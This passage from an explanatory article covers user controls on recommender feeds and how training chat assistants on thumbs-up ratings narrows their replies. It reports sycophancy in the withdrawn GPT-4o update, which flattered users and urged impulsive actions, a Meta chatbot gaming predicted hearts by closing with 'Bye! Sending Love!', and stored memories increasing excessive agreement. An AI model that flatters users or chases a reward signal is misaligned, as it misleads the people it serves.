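| Broader tastes, three months after | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.9 |

People with narrower tastes came back more often, even after the new features were removed. People with broader tastes benefited less. Among them, those with the slider added fewer films to their wish lists than the control group during the test (0.69 per visit against 1.03), and those with the broad row added fewer than the control group after it. One user with narrower tastes complained that the broad row included films the site predicted they would rate below 3 out of 5. MovieLens displays its predicted ratings, so users can see the loss of relevance.

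Some of these differences are probably due to chance. Seven measures, two kinds of user, two periods and three pairs of pages allow 84 comparisons. About four would pass the usual 5% threshold even if the features had no effect, and Sun and colleagues report eight that passed. The rise in logins among people with narrower tastes is the most convincing result because it appeared for both features and in both periods, although the broad row's effect during the test narrowly missed the threshold.

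More visits did not clearly lead to broader viewing. The variety of the films people rated didn't differ significantly between the three pages, during the test or afterwards. People moved the slider less than once on average, so most of its effect can't have come from users adjusting their own lists.

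## User controls, from YouTube's dislike button to written requests

People can usually reject a recommendation by pressing a button, and some services now let them describe what they want in words. How much these controls change a feed depends on how broadly the service interprets them and whether people use them.

### Mozilla's test of YouTube's buttons

YouTube viewers can reject a video by disliking it or deleting it from their watch history. They can also choose "Not interested" or "Don't recommend channel" from a menu on each recommendation. In 2022 Mozilla, the nonprofit whose subsidiary develops the Firefox browser, published *Does This Button Work?*, a test of these controls that used data from 22,722 volunteers.

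According to *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (Liu, Wu and Resnick, 2024), volunteers in the test installed a browser extension that put a "Stop Recommending" button on every recommended video. When they pressed it, the extension pressed one of YouTube's own buttons in the background, and Mozilla assigned that button at random. Without random assignment, comparing the buttons would be unreliable, because people may save "Don't recommend channel" for the channels that annoy them most.

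Mozilla judged the controls by how closely later recommendations resembled the videos people had rejected. *YouTube's 'dislike' button doesn't stop you from seeing videos you don't want* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, deleting a video from the watch history 29%, disliking a video 12%, and "Not interested" 11%. Mozilla also surveyed 2,757 participants and reports that people felt the controls made no difference.

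### Forty rejections of one topic

Liu, Wu and Resnick ran their own test with automated accounts in August 2022, and "Not interested" worked best. Each of the 139 accounts watched 40 videos on one topic: the alt-right, antitheism (atheism that actively criticises religion), left-wing politics or right-wing politics. This raised the topic's share of the top ten homepage recommendations from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each account then repeated one method of rejection 40 times.

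| Control | Success rate in Mozilla's test | Average fall in the topic's share in the account test |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% | 49% |
| Deleting from watch history | 29% | 77% |
| Disliking | 12% | 45% for watched videos, 30% for recommended ones |
| "Not interested" | 11% | 88% |

The topic's share rose by an average of 32% for accounts that only refreshed the homepage. Other accounts watched neutral news instead of rejecting anything, and the share fell by 38%, more than for accounts that disliked recommended videos. Small differences between methods mean little, because only five accounts tested each method on each topic. With ten recommendations per account, "Not interested" reduced left-wing videos from 14 out of 50 to 5 out of 50.

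Repetition probably explains much of the gap between the two results for "Not interested". If each press removed 11% of the remaining videos on a topic, 18 presses would remove 88% in total. Mozilla's volunteers could reject any video, so their presses may have been spread over many topics. They also kept using YouTube normally and may have watched videos similar to those they had rejected, whereas the automated accounts watched nothing while pressing "Not interested".

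The effect of these controls may also depend on where the recommendations appear. In the account test, no method clearly changed the recommendations beside a video that was playing. These were always checked beside the same video on the account's topic, and YouTube presumably picks many of them to match that video, whatever the viewer has rejected.

"Don't recommend channel" did best in one test and much worse than "Not interested" in the other. Repetition can't explain this difference, which probably arose because the tests counted different things. After the accounts had used "Don't recommend channel", at most 2% of their recommendations came from channels they had rejected, but 16% to 24% came from other channels on the same topic. The button largely stops recommendations from the rejected channel, which is enough if the unwanted videos come from one channel but not if dozens of channels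 cover the topic.

YouTube users seem to have the first problem more often. Liu, Wu and Resnick also surveyed 300 American adults. Those who had used "Don't recommend channel" against unwanted recommendations rated its effectiveness at 4.1 out of 5, "Not interested" at 3.4 and disliking at 2.5. In a more recent test of TikTok, Kaplan and colleagues found that "Not Interested" was the most effective explicit signal, but that many accounts saw the topic again once they stopped rejecting it.

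### How far a rejection should reach

A service has to decide how much to remove after a single rejection. Suppose 30 of the next 100 videos in a viewer's feed are about football. The viewer loves the 24 videos of match highlights but hates the other six, which are transfer gossip. One channel posted two of the gossip videos and two of the highlights, and the viewer rejects one of its gossip videos.

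| What the service removes | Unwanted videos removed | Wanted videos removed |
|---|---|---|
| That video | 1 of 6 | 0 of 24 |
| Everything from the channel | 2 of 6 | 2 of 24 |
| All football | 6 of 6 | 24 of 24 |

If the service applies the rejection narrowly, the viewer will think the button is broken. Applying it broadly removes videos the viewer loves, and the service won't get the answers that would correct the mistake. The same problem arose with the rejected vocal jazz track, which led a simple model to lower its prediction for instrumental jazz as well.

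YouTube has said that its controls are not meant to block whole topics. If so, Mozilla's low figures partly reflect a deliberate choice. But repeated presses do seem to affect more than the rejected channels. After the accounts used "Not interested", at most 10% of their recommendations came from channels on the topic that they had not rejected, well below the figure for "Don't recommend channel".

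Even a better guess about how far to go would still be a guess, because the viewer hasn't given a reason. Facebook may now ask for one in follow-up questions after someone presses "Interested" or "Not interested", according to the company, as quoted in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). The football fan could then answer that the problem was the gossip.

*Improving social media for democratic discourse* (2026) proposes that users write instructions for their feed, which the settings would keep in a log. If the service applied an instruction too strongly or too weakly, users could adjust its effect with that instruction's "up" and "down" controls. They could also change old instructions.

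### Controls that let people name a topic

Meta has added written requests to three of its services. Since February 2026, users of Threads, its text-based social network, have been able to address requests to the algorithm in a public post. Emerging Pictures' *Social Media's Next Evolution* gives the example "Dear Algo, show me more posts about podcasts". In June, Threads added "Your Algo", which builds on this tool.

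Instagram introduced "Your Algorithm" in December 2025. It shows people the topics their feed of short videos is tuned to and lets them edit the list or add to it, according to The National (2026). Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has said that people will also be able to choose moods and types of content, according to eMarketer's *Instagram's Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers*. In June 2026, Instagram was testing easier ways to reach the list, including dragging down the home screen, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*.

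In October 2026, Facebook added a chatbot to its version, so users can describe in their own words what they want to see more or less of. Facebook says its main feed and short videos change immediately in response.

In a written request, users can mention items the service has stopped showing them, which they can't do with a yes or a no. If the greedy music service's listener could write "play more A" after A had disappeared, the service would get new feedback about A without using any plays for exploration. The Spotify engineer could likewise have explained in one sentence that the ambient music was for sleeping.

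But the listener has to think of A. Instagram's list shows the topics the system predicts a person likes, so it probably won't include a topic the system dropped after an early skip. The list is better suited to removing a wrong guess than to recovering a missed interest.

A time limit would also let users say whether they want a break from a topic or never want to see it again, which they can't show by pressing a button to reject it.

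Outsiders know little about how well any of these tools work. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student, reviewed the controls on YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook and identified nine common types. Moy concludes in *"Levers of Control" Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media* (Annenberg School for Communication, 2026) that little is known about how the platforms label content or how the tools alter feeds.

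### Bonsai and MySky

Researchers can test more ambitious controls on Bluesky, a social network that lets outside developers build feeds. Bonsai, which El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues (2025) developed, builds a feed from a written description in four stages:

1. A language model turns the description into a list of possible sources and rules for what to include or leave out.
2. The system collects posts from those sources, such as accounts, hashtags and existing feeds.
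3. A language model scores each post against the description.
4. The system ranks the posts according to how much the user cares about relevance, recency and popularity.

*What happens when social media users take back control?* (Schwarz, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants funny posts about dogs and news about Arsenal football club, but nothing distressing or political. Qualities like "funny" and "distressing" are hard to express with keywords, and a thumbs down can't express them. The user can inspect and edit the result at every stage.

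Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for an average of 12 days. They discovered new content and filtered out posts they didn't want, but building a feed took more effort than they were used to. Some enjoyed the work and others found it a strain. El Malki and colleagues suggest combining written requests with conventional ranking by engagement, meaning how likely someone is to react to a post. That would reduce the effort but also reintroduce guessing people's preferences from their behaviour, which Bonsai was designed to avoid.

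Other researchers have tried to make the work easier. Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) put their controls inside the Bluesky feed, so people can adjust it while browsing. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), a language model interviews users until their answers are complete and specific. It then summarizes their preferences and is instructed not to go beyond what they said. This keeps the feed faithful to users' words, but the summary can't include interests they never mentioned.

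MySky, also a Bluesky feed, uses sliders instead of written descriptions. One of its creators, Jonathan Stray, had earlier argued for dropping the term "filter bubble". According to AT Protocol's *MySky*, the feed had more than 60,000 daily users in September 2026, and a way to describe a feed in words was still in preparation.

The sliders control where posts come from and how MySky ranks them. DiResta and Kramer (2026), in *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand*, show a settings panel with this mix of sources:

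| Source | Share |
|---|---|
| Accounts the user follows | 30% |
| Posts liked by those accounts | 20% |
| Authors and topics the user has liked before | 25% |
| Popular posts from the whole network | 25% |

Raising one share lowers the others. A user who feels stuck can get more posts from the other sources by reducing the third, which depends most directly on their own earlier answers. MySky also penalises repeated authors and topics, much as the re-ranking rules penalise similar films. Another pair of sliders balances engagement against how constructive a post is, for example whether it contains reasoned argument or shows curiosity.

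### Whether control widens the range

People can use the same slider to broaden a feed or to narrow it. Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2024) tested this in *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?* with 102 Americans recruited in late 2021. Each participant up-voted or down-voted 30 political articles, which took about an hour. Half also had two sliders for each of 11 topics, one for political stance and one for interest.

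The system gave each article a score:

0.4 × predicted chance of an up-vote + 0.6 × match with the stated profile

Suppose one article has a 90% chance of an up-vote but a match of 0.2, and another has a 40% chance and a match of 0.9. Their scores are 0.48 and 0.70, so the article closer to the user's stated preference ranks first. If the two weights were swapped, the scores would be 0.62 and 0.60, and the article more likely to get an up-vote would rank first. Any service that accepts both requests and clicks has to decide how to weigh them, and that decision largely determines how much control users have.

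The articles had stances from −2 (extremely liberal) to +2 (extremely conservative). The researchers measured extremeness as the average distance from zero among the 200 highest-ranked articles. They measured diversity as the entropy of the five stances, scaled to run from 0 to 1. A feed can do well on one measure and badly on the other:

| Feed | Extremeness | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Half at −2, half at +2 | 2 | 0.43 |
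| All at −1 | 1 | 0 |
| All at 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equal shares of all five stances | 1.2 | 1 |

People with sliders tended to move towards a middle level of extremeness, while voting alone changed little.

| Extremeness at the start | Change with votes only | Change with votes and sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.12 | +0.15 |
| Medium | −0.12 | −0.43 |
| High | −0.01 | −0.40 |

Diversity fell by almost the same amount in both groups, 0.16 with votes only and 0.17 with sliders. Among people who started with moderately diverse articles, it fell less with sliders (0.12 against 0.27). But none of the differences between the groups met the stricter significance threshold the researchers set because they were testing four measures. There is stronger evidence for the overall loss of diversity, which met that threshold in both groups.

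The sliders may have contributed to this loss because people couldn't use them to ask for variety. Each topic had a single setting for average stance. Someone who wanted to read both liberal and conservative articles about taxes could only put the slider in the middle, the same setting as someone who wanted only neutral articles. The researchers mention this limitation but worry that more settings would overwhelm people. People with the sliders already said they enjoyed the system less, although they felt they had learned more about how it worked.

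The experiment also shows that people can't easily tell how narrow their feed is. Participants without sliders said they had seen diverse political views, but far fewer said so after seeing a chart of their articles' stances.

In *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026), Xie and Qi of the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu had the software start the conversation. They first interviewed 12 people who used such feeds daily. All 12 had noticed that their feeds were repetitive, but nine said they wanted something different and couldn't say what. One described opening the search bar and not knowing what to type.

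The RED-REC system offers help after someone has scrolled past about 20 items. It might report that the feed is 75% food and fashion and that the person tends to pause on travel posts. It then shows a few options to click, such as more travel, less food or a surprise, and asks at most one further question. New content replaces about 20% to 30% of the items at each refresh.

In a laboratory study with 28 people, those who used RED-REC explored an average of 7.4 categories, compared with 4.1 for those who had to start the conversation with a chatbot themselves. The RED-REC users also rated their discoveries as more serendipitous. Half of them typed nothing, while the median chatbot user typed 73 characters.

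This is a promising way to counter premature narrowing, because the system suggests interests that the person might never have named. But people can explore a category in a laboratory without coming to like it, and software that invites people to explore should increase exploration at least briefly. The MovieLens slider is a reason for caution, because it brought some people back to the site more often without clearly widening the range of films they rated.

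### How few people use controls

Even a good control does little for people who don't use it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with experts from several large platforms. Most platforms reported that at most a few percent of users use ranking controls other than following accounts. One platform had increased participation as much as tenfold by prompting users and making the controls more visible.

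The survey of YouTube viewers seems to contradict this, because 83% of those who had received unwanted recommendations and knew about "Not interested" had used it to remove them. But that figure excludes people who didn't know about the button. Of all respondents, 44% didn't know it existed, and 65% didn't know about "Don't recommend channel". The 83% also includes anyone who had ever used the button this way, while platforms probably count use over a shorter period.

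A control's default setting can matter far more than the control's existence. Cunningham and colleagues cite an internal Meta document from 2021 about an option to hide the number of likes on posts. When the option was off by default, 0.72% of people turned it on, compared with 35% who left it on when it was on by default.

A small number of rejections can still help other users. Facebook found in 2022 that people used negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when it trained a model to predict dislikes from such feedback and used the predictions in ranking, a survey measure of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and inflammatory viral content fell by 8% to 10%. One risk of sharing feedback this way is that some people report or block posts to push them down for everyone. Some platforms limit how much such signals count.

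### Feeds without profiling

Article 38 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. Profiling means automatically using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests, so a list of the most popular videos would meet the requirement. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that Meta has agreed to offer teenagers in the United States a chronological feed as part of a legal settlement.

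Turning off profiling breaks the feedback loop, but it doesn't guarantee a wide range of content. A list of popular videos can be narrow, and it is the same for everyone. Feeds without profiling can also be worse in other ways. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Over three months, those users spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram.

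The law requires platforms to offer the option but does not require them to make it the default. Researchers estimated in 2022 that between 1% and 10% of Twitter users had switched to the chronological feed, which Twitter already offered.

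## Chat assistants trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under their replies. A video app uses each person's answers to adjust that person's feed, but a company that trains an assistant on thumbs pools all its users' answers to adjust one model they share. If training makes some kind of reply rarer, it becomes rarer for everyone, including people who would have liked it. Training on thumbs therefore mainly reduces collective diversity, although assistants that remember their users can also narrow what one person gets.

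### Training on accepted and rejected replies

A language model writes by drawing one fragment of text after another at random, using probabilities it has learned. Every possible reply to a prompt therefore has a probability, which training can change. Developers usually train the model first to predict huge amounts of text, then to imitate good replies, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Preference tuning comes next and raises the probability of replies that people like.

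The standard methods of preference tuning need someone to compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, but a person who clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down has usually seen only one reply. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for learning from such labels, called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization. It is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss relative to a reference point.

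For each labelled reply, the method calculates how far training has changed its probability:

r = ln(new probability / old probability)

It then gives the reply a value, using the same S-shaped curve as logistic regression, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ):

value of an accepted reply = σ(β(r − z))

value of a rejected reply = σ(β(z − r))

Here z is the reference point, the average of r over the replies the new model gives. The constant β, usually 0.1, sets how quickly the value levels off. Training raises the average value, which makes accepted replies more probable and rejected replies less probable. If the model raises the probability of an accepted reply only through a crude change that affects all its replies, z rises too and the value stays the same. Because the value levels off, a label that strongly contradicts what the model has learned has little effect, which limits the damage from mistaken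 labels.

The formula also shows what happens when users disagree. Suppose a share a of them accept a reply, and acceptances and rejections have equal weight. With x = β(r − z), the reply's average value is

aσ(x) + (1 − a)(1 − σ(x)) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)σ(x)

For a given reference point, raising a response's probability increases this value only if a is above one half. Training therefore lowers the probability of a joke that 40% of people like, though less strongly than that of a joke nobody likes. Designers can lower this threshold by giving acceptances more weight.

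Ethayarajh and colleagues see following the majority as an advantage, because real feedback is noisy and contradictory. They prove that Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method that learns from comparisons, can favour the reply that most people like less. Their argument is convincing when the minority's labels are mistakes, but less so when the minority has different tastes, such as liking an unusual joke.

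In the researchers' tests, the new method matched or beat DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. On one model, it still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the accepted replies, which is encouraging because real feedback is often lopsided. However, they made their labels by splitting up existing comparisons, so the tests don't show how well the method handles real thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

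### How a small preference becomes a large one

The effect on variety is easiest to calculate for the standard objective, which rewards acceptance and penalises changes to the original model:

average acceptance rate − β × Σ new × ln(new / old)

The penalty keeps the model close to the old version, which already writes sensible text. The sum measures the mismatch between the new and old probabilities, much as C did for calibrated lists, and β is now the penalty weight. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization doesn't maximise exactly this objective, but its β also limits how far the model moves from the old version.

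At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one reply to another brings no gain. This means that acceptance rate − β ln(new / old) must be the same for every reply, which gives

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(acceptance rate / β)

Suppose a model has three possible replies to a prompt, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Users accept the first reply 80% of the time and each of the others 70% of the time.

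| Penalty weight | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Average acceptance | Equivalent number of equal replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 30% | 20% | 75.0% | 2.8 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 16% | 11% | 77.3% | 2.1 |
| 0.05 | 88% | 7% | 5% | 78.8% | 1.6 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 79.9% | 1.0 |

With a penalty weight of 0.02, the model loses almost all its variety, while acceptance rises by five percentage points. One in five users rejects the first reply, and those users now get it nearly every time. Unlike the greedy music service's lock-in, this happens even when the acceptance rates are known exactly, so more evidence wouldn't prevent it.

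In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue that mode collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few typical outputs, comes from the objective rather than the algorithm that optimises it. Linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability. Replies with equal rewards also keep their old proportions, so a good reply that was rare before training doesn't become as common as an equally good one that was already common. The second reply, for example, stays one and a half times as common as the third at every penalty weight.

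Repeated training can have the same effect as a lower penalty. If each round measures the penalty from the latest version of the model and acceptance rates stay the same, five rounds at 0.1 give the same result as one round at 0.02. Companies often update their models. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta went through 15 versions of the model behind its AI characters.

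### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In spring 2025, OpenAI changed how it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train ChatGPT. On 25 April it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Such excessive agreement is called sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

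The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably increased sycophancy further because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. But this was an early assessment and gave no figures for the separate changes, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs data contributed.

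OpenAI's standard tests before the release had looked good, but they didn't measure sycophancy. The small group of users in an A/B test also seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the users' response. One weakness was that OpenAI judged its A/B tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that uses those ratings.

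Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results were good. It also planned to give hands-on testing more weight and to let some users try new versions early. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

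Meta ran an experiment that better isolates the effect of user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a heart. Users gave hearts to only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of the chatbot that differed only in how much weight this prediction had.

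| Weight of predicted hearts | Change in hearts in a live test |
|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% |
| 0.3 | +28% |

As the researchers gave hearts more weight, the chatbot became more bubbly and scored lower on helpfulness and safety. When they weighted hearts too heavily, it began ending replies with "Bye! Sending Love!" Users often gave hearts when a conversation ended warmly, so the model had learned to say goodbye. As with the Spotify engineer's sleep music, the positive feedback was real, but the system misinterpreted it.

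Meta later used such signals more cautiously. For its AI characters, Nie and colleagues relied mainly on trained annotators' judgements. They used predictions of whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep talking only to select training examples, because signals from live users remained noisy even after heavy filtering.

Flattery and loss of variety are different faults. A model can flatter people in many ways, and one that tells everyone the same coffee joke lacks variety but isn't flattering anyone. Flattery can increase variety across users, since a model that agrees with everyone gives opposite replies to people with opposite views. Tests for sycophancy compare a reply with the truth or with what a neutral user would get, while tests for variety compare replies with one another.

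### Do all assistants give the same replies?

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers, such as requests for stories or slogans. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. To measure how similar two replies were, they used software to turn each reply into a list of numbers and compared the lists. Pairs with similar meanings score close to 1, and unrelated pairs score close to 0.

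A typical model's 50 replies to a request had an average similarity above 0.8 on 79% of the requests. Replies from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page about success and wealth. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the researchers saw two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

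Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that a similarity of 0.8 means little without a fair comparison. The original study used replies to unrelated requests as its comparison, and those are bound to differ. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared pairs of replies to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8. The figure for the original study's replies was 61%, even with a setting meant to increase variety. Some convergence therefore remains, but much less than the original comparison suggested.

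They also sorted 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models by what each compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the replies. Many other images appeared much less often, including a sculptor, the second most common, at 18.4%, and a weaver, the fourth, at 13.6%. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

Neither study shows that the models are narrower than people. Comparing time to a river goes back at least to Heraclitus, and human writers might choose it very often too. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human replies but suspected that language models had written most of what they received.

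### Which stage of training removes variety

Comparing finished models can't show whether feedback caused their lack of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) instead compares versions of Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers published a version from every stage of training. The study collected 16 replies per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the original model's diversity.

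| Version | Imitating good replies | Preference tuning with DPO | Final reward training | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Skipped | Skipped | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation, before the model had learned from any acceptances or rejections. The Think version imitated replies from two other models, while Instruct used more sources and lost less variety at this stage. Preference tuning accounts for about a third of Instruct's total loss and very little of Think's, so thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings shouldn't be blamed for all the sameness of chat assistants. However, the study doesn't measure the effect of these ratings directly, because Olmo's preference data came largely from AI models rather than users.

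Some of the variety disappeared because the models gave fewer wrong replies, which did users no harm. On one set of programming tasks, this explained most of the decline, and only 38% was narrowing among correct replies. On a test of following instructions, that share was 83%. When the models wrote stories, a language model acting as judge preferred the trained models' stories to the original model's more than 97% of the time, but the equivalent number of distinct stories among 16 fell from 6.9 to about 2.6.

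Human judgements can also reduce variety by favouring the familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, examined 6,874 pairs of replies that people had rated equally correct. The raters tended to find a reply more helpful if a model that had only learned to predict text, without any later tuning, considered it more probable. The researchers describe this as an extra reward of α × ln(old probability), which changes the optimum to

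new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true reward / β)

Their estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. Any positive α makes common replies more common, even among equally good replies. If the three replies in the earlier example had equal true rewards and α equalled β, the first one's share would rise from 50% to 66%. However, part of the measured bias may reflect real quality, since two equally correct replies can differ in clarity.

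Google had a similar problem when it used viewers' reactions to train a model that proposed new interests. The model's proposals narrowed to a few popular words.

### Asking for several replies

The simplest remedy is to change the request. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes asking for five replies along with the probability of each. A model asked for one joke about coffee tends to give the most typical joke, but even a typical list of five jokes is varied. The table gives diversity scores from 0 to 100, averaged over several models.

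| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five replies | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five replies with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

People who compared the results also found the last method the most varied. But for jokes, almost 90% of the improvement came from asking for five jokes, not from asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) also found no consistent benefit from asking for probabilities. On simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for 100 answers, and 87.2% when also asked for probabilities. A smaller model did slightly better with the probabilities.

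Rewording a request for a single reply helps too. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the replies they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, though, so part of the gain may be in wording.

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that changing how people use a model can't by itself fix the loss of variety. They base this on a narrow test, in which turning off a model's step-by-step reasoning restored no variety. Verbalized sampling recovered about two thirds of the original model's diversity in one experiment, which suggests that much of that diversity survives training. But users have to know to ask for it, and few people use even the simple controls on their feeds. A company could reword users'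 requests automatically, as Schaeffer and colleagues suggest.

### Rewarding rare good replies

Developers can also change the training objective. GX-Chen and colleagues give good but rare replies an extra reward, just large enough to make them as probable as a common good reply. In the three-reply example with a penalty weight of 0.1, counting all three replies as good and using the first as the standard gives

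adjusted reward = 0.8 + 0.1 × ln(0.5 / old probability)

The rewards become 0.80, 0.85 and 0.89, and each reply ends up with a third of the probability. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in their tests. In the example, average acceptance falls from 75% before training to 73.3%, because the two less popular replies now appear more often. Developers also have to decide which replies count as good, and if the cut-off were 75% acceptance, only the first reply would qualify.

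*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes dividing each reward by the reply's current probability. Without a penalty, this makes probabilities proportional to rewards, so the three replies would get 36%, 32% and 32%. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) instead trains a model to write in distinct ways, each with its own marker, so developers can request variety directly.

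These methods also matter for later training, because a reply that appears three times in a thousand gets almost no ratings, and the company learns little about it. *PRISM* (2026) describes a similar problem in mathematics and programming, where a model that keeps producing versions of one solution gets little feedback on anything else and stops improving.

### Assistants that remember too much

Many assistants now store facts about a user and use them in later conversations, which can narrow the replies that person gets. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) call the overuse of such facts over-personalisation. In one of their examples, the assistant has stored the fact that a user likes cooking. When the user asks how two internet protocols differ, a good reply wouldn't mention food.

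Researchers wrote 1,700 test questions based on long conversations involving 20 users and tried four memory systems with six models. The questions tested whether the assistant brought up irrelevant facts, agreed with false claims or gave similar replies to different questions. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%.

Part of this drop comes from how the test is designed. An assistant without memory can't mention a user's love of cooking, so it scores almost 100 on questions where that is irrelevant. The measure of repetition is fairer, because an assistant can repeat itself with or without memory. On a scale where 100 means completely different replies, GPT-4o-mini scored 72 without memory and between 54 and 63 with it.

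Hu and colleagues found two reasons. The memory systems retrieved stored facts even when none were relevant, and the models gave those facts more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention here is a number that controls how strongly each piece of text affects the model's reply. Filtering or condensing the memories improved scores by up to 20%, but the most effective methods often made the assistant worse at recalling facts it needed.

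Memory can also make assistants more sycophantic. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. A stored profile of the user produced the largest increases in excessive agreement, including a rise of 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models became more likely to echo a user's views only when they could infer those views accurately. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) found that memory systems increased sycophancy more than giving the model the full chat history did, and that much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to store, possibly because a short note such as "prefers direct advice" leaves out the situation in which the person said it.

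Applying a stored preference to the wrong task isn't always premature narrowing, because the preference may be accurate. Someone who likes short, informal replies may still want a formal letter to a landlord. *BenchPreS* (2026) tests whether assistants can hold back a stored preference that doesn't suit the task.

A preference stored after a single remark is riskier. If someone plans one vegetarian dinner for a friend and the assistant records that they want vegetarian recipes, it may stop suggesting anything else, and the user then can't rate the dishes it leaves out. OP-Bench tests only single replies, so it can't measure how often such a mistake lasts.
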